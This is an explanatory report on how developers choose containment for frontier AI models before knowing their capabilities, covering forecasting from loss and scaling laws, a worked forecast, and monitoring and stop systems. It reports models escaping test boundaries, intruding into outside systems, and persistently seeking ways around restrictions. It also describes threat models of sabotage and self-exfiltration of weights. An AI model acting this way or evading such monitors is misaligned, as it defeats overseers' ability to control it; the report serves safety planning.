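# Deciding how to contain an AI model before its dangerous capabilities are known

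## Why containment has to be chosen before capability is known

Containing an AI model means limiting what it can reach while running and who can reach it. Developers do this by cutting the model off from networks, restricting its tools, protecting the files that store it, monitoring its activity and keeping a way to stop it. Containment matters most for models with dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as the ability to attack well-defended computer systems or help make biological weapons.

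How tightly to contain a model depends on what it can do. A model that writes clumsy code can run in a loosely guarded environment, while a model that finds unknown flaws in hardened software needs a much stronger one. Developers cannot tell what a model can do from its design. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues observed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that the most advanced models display new capabilities that their developers often did not foresee. Developers have to run the model to discover its abilities, and running it already requires some containment, so they must choose that containment before they have the evidence to justify it.

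Always choosing the strictest containment would avoid the problem, but it would use more computing power and delay work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Many of the company's training and testing jobs also had to wait while engineers moved them to more secure environments. Containment that is too loose is most dangerous in computer security, because a model could use the abilities being tested to defeat the containment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a model able to act on its own for long periods and bypass monitoring or sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted software) could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all its other risks.

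### From training to release

A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This gives it broad knowledge, but it takes no actions in the world at this stage. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks require tools, so the model writes and runs code and operates other software before its training has finished.

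During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that they can test. They may use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, to compare models or decide how often to test checkpoints. In a dangerous-capability test, the model attempts tasks that stand in for a harmful activity, such as breaking into a practice network or solving problems that arise in laboratory work with pathogens. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. The published set of these rules is called a frontier safety framework.

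Internal deployment is use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Release opens the model to outside users, normally behind production safeguards: trained refusals, classifiers that block harmful requests or answers, and monitoring for misuse.

### When an unassessed model runs

A model runs on at least six occasions before anyone has fully assessed it. These usually come in the order below, although staff sometimes start using a model before the dangerous-capability tests are complete.

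1. Tests of pretraining checkpoints. Staff give the model text and read what comes back, so it can reach very little unless they connect tools. It also has few safeguards of its own. As OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and act as its developer intends. Containment at this point is mostly a matter of protecting the weights.

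2. Reinforcement learning. The model runs code and uses tools, and in some runs it has had a path to the internet. By OpenAI's account, the company counted its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk workloads, because they can combine advanced capability with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It focused its monitoring on these runs and on internal deployments, and did not monitor every training run that used tools. It has since widened the monitoring, and in October 2026 it said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

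3. Dangerous-capability tests by the developer. The model gets tools, plenty of computing and a practice target. Testers remove its refusals and often switch off the other production safeguards as well, which leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main barrier.

4. Tests by outside organisations. The developer now relies partly on someone else's containment. In 2026 two of OpenAI's testing partners found that its models had gone beyond the intended test boundaries and reached the public internet, under reduced safeguards, as OpenAI disclosed.

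5. Internal deployment. What the model can reach widens sharply, since employees may use it with the internet and with company systems. Under the rules that EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises, OpenAI first checks that the model follows intended behaviour and that monitors can detect unsafe actions.

6. Release. The model can reach whatever its users connect it to, and the production safeguards are on. Even now the assessment may be incomplete. GPT-3 had existed for many months, as Shevlane and colleagues recalled, before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance.

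The risks of internal deployment are easy to underrate because the model has already passed some tests by then. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to a limited group of staff. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped and reported back, and the existing tests had not caught this. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that limited use can reveal what tests miss, and also evidence that the model had more access than its assessment justified.

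Developers have tended to apply the most complete safeguards at release, when they know most about the model, and thinner ones at earlier stages. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, made a similar complaint in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). He said that models inside the laboratories had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that running them without safeguards was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he did not point to a specific case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, partly addresses this complaint. It relies on isolation during research, to make up for how little the company knows about the model at that stage. It then relies on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and on protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

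### Why the capability test is itself a risky moment

A dangerous-capability test has to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so testers use elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, extra computing, further training or removing refusals. OpenAI's framework calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, the highest-capability settings, and the best available scaffolds (software around the model that helps it plan, use tools and try again). If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also consider training the model further, since attackers could do the same.

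Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do with better elicitation. A developer can allow for this gap with a safety margin, by acting on test results that fall short of the dangerous level of capability. If it cannot rule out that a model is above a threshold, it can treat the model as if it were, which is called precautionary classification.

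Good elicitation conflicts with tight containment because testers give the model tools that extend what it can reach and remove refusals that might have stopped it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has similarly acknowledged that its models gained access to three companies' systems during testing. Gioino notes that they were running without the safety monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on public versions.

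Measuring a model's capabilities requires only some of this risk. Refusals and blocking classifiers hide capability, so testers have to remove them to find the most a model can do. A monitor that alerts a person does not lower the score unless someone intervenes, and properly isolating the practice network from the real internet does not lower it either. There is therefore much less reason to run a capability test without monitoring than to run it without refusals. OpenAI's later practice is consistent with this reasoning. Since August 2026, it has required monitoring for all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol.

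Mistakes in setting up the test add to the hazard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had internet access by accident and did not technically escape their sandbox. A model may have access that the testers don't know about, and a capable model may discover it before they do.

### Three dangers that call for different containment

Before release, a model can lead to catastrophe if someone steals its weights, if people with access misuse it, or if it takes unauthorised actions itself. A measure that works well against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others.

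A model can be stolen even when it is not running. Someone who copies the weights can run them anywhere, without monitors, and can train away the refusals. A sandbox around the running model does little to stop a thief from taking the file from storage. Strong information security helps more, with few people able to access the weights and tight control over data leaving the network. Theft is also the hardest danger to undo. Withdrawing a public service ends misuse through that service, and halting internal use ends misuse by staff, but halting a training run leaves the weights on the developer's machines, where they can still be stolen. The evaluation group METR made this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* and advised laboratories to secure their weights before developing still more powerful models.

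Before a model is released, employees, contractors and testers could misuse it. METR had in mind staff who might use a model for their own ideological or practical ends. Cutting off the model's internet access doesn't stop them, because they can read a dangerous answer on the screen and take the information with them. Restricting who can use the model, logging their queries and having the model refuse dangerous requests all help. But the capability test requires a copy of the model that hardly ever refuses, so the developer has to guard that copy especially carefully.

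In unauthorised action, the model pursues its task, or some unintended goal, by means that nobody approved. METR's examples include a model sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights off company hardware and winning human supporters by persuasion or coercion. This can happen without anyone intending harm, so vetting staff does not help. The useful measures are isolation, narrow permissions, monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and a fast way to stop the model.

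The ordering problem affects all three dangers, but it is most severe for unauthorised action. Without measuring the model precisely, a developer can estimate the skill of likely thieves and limit misuse by choosing whom to trust. But whether a sandbox is strong enough depends on the ability of the model inside it, which the developer has not yet measured. The dangers can also combine, as when a model steals its own weights by copying them to an outside machine. For this reason, Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to plan for harm from insiders, outsiders and the model itself.

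### Who raised the problem

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a May 2023 paper by Shevlane and 20 colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out most of the elements of choosing containment in advance. It proposed that developers evaluate weaker models before a large training run, try to forecast the results for the planned model, and repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. Sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause training. After training, developers should widen the model's exposure to the outside world gradually, as evidence of its safety accumulates. The paper added that even internal deployment could require evaluation first.

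Shevlane and colleagues also warned that testing could do damage. In one early evaluation of GPT-4, testers had the model write deceptive messages to a real worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In the extreme case, they wrote, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself "could end in actual proliferation". But this warning is the last of four hazards they list, and it is followed by only a brief recommendation that evaluators establish safety protocols where necessary. They put evaluation at the centre of their scheme and said much less about how strong containment should be during testing.

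In a January 2025 post, METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Testing shortly before release makes sense for cars and toys, it said, because the main risk of such products falls on the customer. METR compared powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment. It wanted laboratories to keep testing before release, but also to test earlier and forecast better, and at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

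By late 2026, OpenAI had accepted much of this. In September, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a given activity with a given model is acceptably safe. A safety case for the next stretch of training must cover a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

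Developers can respond to the ordering problem in three ways, which they can combine. They can predict a model's capabilities from smaller models and earlier checkpoints, and set the containment to match the forecast. They can start with containment strict enough to hold even if the model is considerably more capable than they expect. Or they can test in stages, beginning with tests in which the model can affect little and allowing riskier ones only when the earlier results support it.

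## Predicting a model's capabilities from smaller and earlier models

Developers can forecast a model's capabilities before training it. They plan large training runs months ahead, and by then they have usually tested several smaller or older models. If performance improves regularly with scale, they can extend the pattern to the planned model. Most methods do this in two steps. Researchers first estimate how well the new model will predict text, which they can do quite accurately. They then use that estimate to predict the model's success at tasks such as breaking into a practice network. This second step is much less reliable.

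### From computing power to loss

In pretraining, a model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers measure both loss and perplexity on held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

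A scaling law describes how loss falls as training uses more computing power. In its common form it is a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A and α from small models. Each time C is multiplied by a given factor, the part of the loss above E shrinks by a fixed proportion. If α were 0.05, quadrupling the computation would remove about 7% of that part, and quadrupling it again would remove about 7% of what was left. The part above E forms a straight line when plotted against C on logarithmic axes.

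The regularity holds over many orders of magnitude, according to *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter. It lets teams fit a curve to a set of small models and then commit a year of computing time to a large one.

But the constants hold only for a particular way of training. A team that finds a better algorithm or better data will get a lower loss than the old curve gives for the same computation. Effective compute is meant to correct for this, but the team has to know how much computation each improvement saves. The correction can be large. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from a disclosure by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Someone who applied an older curve to the true amount of computation would probably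 have expected weaker models.

### From loss to success at tasks

Early attempts at forecasting, among them OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023, tried to predict task performance directly from a model's size, data or computation. The relationship turned out to be noisy, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, recount. Many researchers now go through loss instead. Two models that reach the same loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, even if one is larger and the other read more text. In the best case the relationship is simple:

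y = a · e^(c·x) + b

In the formula, y is the task score and x is the loss on held-out text. Researchers fit a, b and c using the smaller models, then put in the large model's predicted loss to get its predicted score.

Lourie and colleagues checked how often the best case occurs by re-examining 46 common tasks from an earlier study. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for the formula to work. On the other 28, as loss improved, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. The sudden rise is the most worrying pattern for choosing containment, because it can't be predicted from the small models' results.

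A developer could also reach opposite conclusions about two training methods from the same models, depending on which held-out text it uses to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 appeared much better when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the held-out text reversed which collection seemed better.

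Small differences in how researchers set up a test can have a similar effect. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study but improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

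These were ordinary benchmarks, and the models in the second study had at most a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. So the 39% figure doesn't estimate how often a large developer would succeed in forecasting the results of a hacking test. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods may overcome the difficulties. But their result does show that developers can't assume a task will follow a smooth curve without checking.

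*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay fixed, even if the scale, the model's architecture or the way it divides text into tokens changes. This favours forecasting from small models trained on the same data as the planned one. Last year's flagship may be closer in size, but its results are a weaker guide if the developer has since changed the data.

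### Why scores jump

Some sudden rises in measured capability come from how testers score a task. Suppose an attack on a practice network has ten steps, the model must complete all of them, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. If the model completes each step 70% of the time, it finishes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of the time, at 90% it finishes 35%, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Steady improvement at the individual steps therefore produces a score that stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

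Testers can often smooth the curve by giving credit for each step, but Lourie and colleagues point to other research in which some abilities still appeared abruptly under a different metric. Developers also still need the all-or-nothing score, which is the one that matters for safety, because an attacker gains little from completing nine steps out of ten. It makes sense to use partial credit alongside that score as an early indicator.

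Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because a forecast of loss is not enough to predict the score. Loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, but whether the model picks that answer also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. A model that gives the correct answer 40% will choose it if the three wrong answers get 20% each, but not if one of them gets 45%.

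Dangerous capabilities are also harder to forecast because there is less data. Researchers can measure the loss of very small models, so they have plenty of points for the loss curve. But small models score zero on a hard suite of hacking tasks, which gives almost no information about how fast scores will rise later. The forecast then rests on the few largest models that score above zero, which are expensive and may have been trained with somewhat different methods.

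### Agents and rare behaviour

Forecasting is even harder for agents, which are models that use tools and take many actions in pursuit of a goal. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared two forecasting methods. A one-step forecast predicts a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or training computation. A two-step forecast first estimates a general measure of ability, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that estimate into a score on the agent benchmark.

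They used two such general measures. One was an Elo rating, like a chess player's, based on comparing models with each other. The other was the first principal component of the models' benchmark results, which is the single number that best accounts for the differences between models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) had similarly inferred hidden ability factors and used them in place of scale.

The first step of the two-step design can draw on more data, because far more models have been scored on general tests than on difficult agent tests. The S-shape also keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%. The design's main weakness is that its second step assumes the next model will turn general ability into success on agent tasks in the same way as earlier models. A better scaffold or training aimed at a particular kind of task can make that assumption false. Using the release date as the input also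 assumes that progress will continue at its past pace.

Average scores are also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to get out of its sandbox in one run out of every 100,000. A test of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no attempts. If the developer's staff then use the model for 10 million runs, they should expect about 100 attempts. When a test of 10,000 runs contains no attempts, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300, which would still allow up to about 3,000 attempts in 10 million runs.

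So a developer has to extrapolate from a small number of runs to a large number, as well as from a small model to a large one. Extrapolating across runs is necessary even if the forecast of average capability is perfect. It matters for containment because containment fails if the model escapes even once in thousands of attempts.

### The debate over perplexity in late 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the techniques that make modern AI useful mostly draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so progress at prediction should track progress in general. To support the idea, OpenAI published loss figures that laboratories normally keep secret. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence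 post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. The post also proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a broader proposal that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made eight days later. Laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

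Perplexity is about the safest thing to measure on a new model, which is an advantage for someone choosing containment. Staff give a checkpoint held-out text and record the probabilities it assigns, with no tools, network access or practice target. They can do this well before the dangerous-capability tests.

It is much harder to know what a given value implies. Pachocki did not know which capabilities would appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and acknowledged that OpenAI might not be testing for them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A developer could forecast the next model's perplexity exactly and still not know whether that model could attack a well-defended network.

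#### Gains that loss does not capture

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and he used OpenAI's own figures to show how much it therefore misses. He compared those figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal reports the values.

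| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

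Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but does not set an upper bound. A lower bound can show that a model needs stronger containment, but not that weaker containment is enough, which is what a developer under pressure to save time and computing power will want to conclude.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. He used a wider set of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability index from its release date and its log-perplexity before reinforcement learning. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52%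 (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models as a group improved.

A forecast based only on loss would therefore have missed roughly half of each year's progress in these models. Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. It might be higher for a developer that is expanding reinforcement learning quickly, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests.

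#### Trends that break

The two measures also began to improve faster at different times, which is another reason for caution. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's log-perplexity was still falling at the slower rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links that change to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

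When loss finally accelerated, the capability indices did not show a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

The acceleration may also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's held-out data came from its own codebase, and the company admits there is not much of it. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, which Mowshowitz thinks is probably mistaken. Ivanov's results give Mowshowitz some support. Ivanov's estimate changed little whether he measured perplexity on web text, code or a mixture of other material. But results from individual datasets agreed less closely than results from mixtures of several, which fits the warning from Lourie and colleagues about relying on one held-out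 text.

If the break is real, it may have an ordinary cause. The forum writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then used its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. Similarly, nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that model capabilities began improving faster once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, perhaps because the two companies expanded reinforcement learning at different times.

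Neither explanation is certain, but both suggest that a developer should adjust its forecast for the changes it is planning and widen the range whenever one of them is new. An outsider extending the trend would have missed these breaks, but people inside the company would have known that a large change to the training method was coming, even if they could not say how much it would add.

#### Gaming and comparison between companies

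Kaplan's other objections, summarised in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), concern a limit that several companies would share. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. As an extreme case, Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company set on sabotaging its own score could do it easily.

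Even when companies report honestly, their perplexity figures can't be compared directly if their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity per token. A naive comparison would make Anthropic seem closer to any fixed limit. Researchers can adjust for this, as Ivanov did for the open-weight models. Kaplan says the two companies' published curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because they use different data and units.

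The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A developer making a private forecast can ignore some of these problems, because it has little reason to falsify its own loss and can use the same tokens and held-out text for all its models. It still has to account for the effect of reinforcement learning, because the model it has to contain is the one that comes out of that stage, or is still going through it with access to tools.

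Kaplan also proposes that companies track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would capture much of what loss leaves out. But the first two require running the trained model, and testing whether it can evade monitors is itself risky. The results can inform decisions about the next stage of the model's use, but they come too late to determine how to contain the model when it first runs. A developer still has to base that decision on a forecast.

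### A worked forecast

For example, a hypothetical developer has trained four models, each with four times the computation of the one before. It has tested them on a suite of dangerous tasks and has set its capability threshold at a score of 60%. It now plans a fifth model with four times the computation of the fourth.

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they cannot go above 100%. The developer therefore converts each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero.

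| Model | Computation, relative to model 1 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | −2.94 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 3 | 16 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 4 | 64 | 35% | −0.62 |
| 5 (forecast) | 256 | 54% | 0.16 |

The best-fitting straight line through the four log-odds rises by about 0.78 for each fourfold increase in computation. Extending it by one more fourfold increase gives log-odds of 0.16, or a score of 54%, just under the threshold.

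The developer also needs to know how wrong the forecast could be. Suppose the errors in its past forecasts are normally distributed, with a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 0.5 in log-odds. A 90% range then extends 1.645 × 0.5, or about 0.82, on either side of the forecast of 0.16, which corresponds to scores from about 34% to 73%. The 60% threshold has log-odds of 0.41, which is 0.25, or about half a standard deviation, above the forecast. The fifth model therefore has about a 31% chance of exceeding it.

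The past error matters here because the fit alone would understate the uncertainty. The four points lie almost exactly on the line, so if the developer judged its uncertainty only by the fit, it would get a 90% range of about 52% to 56% and conclude that the model was almost certain to stay below the threshold. But four points can fall on a line by luck, and a close fit to old models does not show that the next one will continue the pattern.

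The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the raw percentages gives about 43%. A curve in which the score grows by a constant proportion at each step gives 70%, well over the threshold. Using log-odds is reasonable because it keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%, but four scores are too few to determine which curve is right.

The fourth model's score affects the forecast more than any other score. In a straight-line fit to four evenly spaced points, an error in the last log-odds value shifts the predicted log-odds for the fifth by the same amount. If better elicitation would have raised model 4's score from 35% to 40%, the forecast would become 59%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold would rise from 31% to about 47%. The developer would do better to test its latest model again with more effort before refining the curve.

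Reinforcement learning could make the forecast more inaccurate. Extending the line assumes that the fifth model will gain about as much from it, relative to its size, as the earlier ones did. If the developer instead doubles its efforts at that stage and this adds 0.5 to the model's log-odds, the central forecast rises to 66% and the chance of exceeding the threshold rises to about 69%. New tools or a better scaffold would have a similar effect. Past errors were also typically about 0.5, so a change of this kind could reverse the conclusion without being unusually large.

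The error of 0.5 is an estimate, and an imprecise one if the developer has made only a few forecasts. If the true figure were 1.0, the 90% range would run from about 18% to 86%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold would be about 40%. These calculations do not allow for a sudden jump of the kind that Lourie and colleagues found, because the earlier models' results would not have shown it. A model could also stay below 60% on the test suite and still be dangerous at something the suite does not include.

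The developer should therefore record the 31% forecast together with its assumptions, especially how much reinforcement learning it expects to do and how hard it tried to draw out model 4's abilities. If either changes before training ends, the forecast is out of date. Whether a 31% chance is high enough to justify stronger containment depends on how bad it would be to contain the model too weakly and how bad it would be to contain it more than necessary.

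## Choosing the level of containment to start with

To decide whether a 31% chance justifies stronger containment, the developer has to know what it involves, how much risk it removes and what its drawbacks are. OpenAI is a useful source because it rebuilt its research environment in 2026, after its models had accessed outside systems without permission, and published some of the drawbacks.

### What strict containment consists of

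Cutting off the live internet does the most to limit what a model can affect. OpenAI now does this for all frontier training and intends to continue until better safeguards exist, according to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026). Its models instead search and browse a stored copy of the web, which lets them practise finding information and operating websites without touching real ones. The machines they run on still have outside connections, which the company needs to run and monitor its experiments, so it also has to restrict outgoing traffic and movement between internal systems, as 林 explains in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (2026).

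Strict containment also separates workloads (individual jobs such as a training run or a test) so that a model that breaks out of one does not gain access to the rest. OpenAI requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs code written by a model, and for ordinary software that a model's output could compromise. It designed the network controls so that one broken component does not by itself open a path to the internet. It has also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time and not just for a particular task, so a model that takes over an account gains less.

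The weights need their own protection. In earlier proposals reported by The Decoder, OpenAI suggested keeping weights encrypted until they are loaded onto a chip, and allowing only authorised chips to decrypt them. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it. These proposals do not show how well any developer protects its weights today.

Monitoring has to use little enough computing power to run all the time but be thorough enough to recognise a problem, so OpenAI does it in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical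 security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last component is a fast way to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system first sends Control Room the workload's identifier. When that workload next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the workload still has permission, and refuses the request if it does not. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until service returns. A model therefore could not keep itself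 running by disabling Control Room, but a fault in Control Room would also interrupt legitimate work.

The 35 seconds are a small part of the total response time. If the alert takes 30 minutes and staff use their full 30 minutes to examine it, an hour passes before the stop begins. 林 reports that in September 2026, one training job kept running for about two and a half hours after staff had begun looking into an alert. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has since made the stop automatic in at least one case, when monitoring detects that a training job has reached the internet. An automatic stop suits this case because a job meant to run offline has no legitimate reason to reach the internet. Odd reasoning or an unusual command is much harder to judge, and stopping jobs automatically for those would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

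### What it costs

Monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing power by OpenAI's figure, though the share varies substantially between kinds of work. At 20%, a developer that spends $30 million running a model during training and testing would pay about $6 million more.

Delay can easily cost more than that. After the first incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff examined the workloads one by one before letting them resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI slowed development of Astra, an upcoming model, until the right safeguards were in place.

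Strict containment delays safety research along with other work. A team that studies how to detect sabotage, for example, needs to run capable models, often with tools. These delays also hold back decisions about containment, because safety research produces much of the evidence the developer needs to judge whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, which seems the right order, but even those had to wait for engineers to build the environments.

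The pressure that strict containment puts on staff is harder to estimate. Researchers who wait weeks for permission have reasons to ask for exceptions, describe a job as less risky than it is, or do the work on an older system with weaker controls. Containment is then looser than the developer's records show. A moderately strict level that people follow may be safer than a very strict one that they work around, so a developer should include the work of making the secure environment convenient to use in its containment budget.

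### Four starting rules

Suppose the hypothetical developer has two levels of containment. It used the standard level for model 4, and the strict level adds the measures described above. The developer could use any of four rules to choose the level for model 5, which it expects to score 54%.

| Starting rule | Score to compare with the 60% threshold | Level for model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the last assessed model | 35% | Standard |
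| Last assessed model plus a margin of 20 points | 55% | Standard |
| Top of the forecast range | 73% | Strict |
| Maximum for every new model | None needed | Strict |

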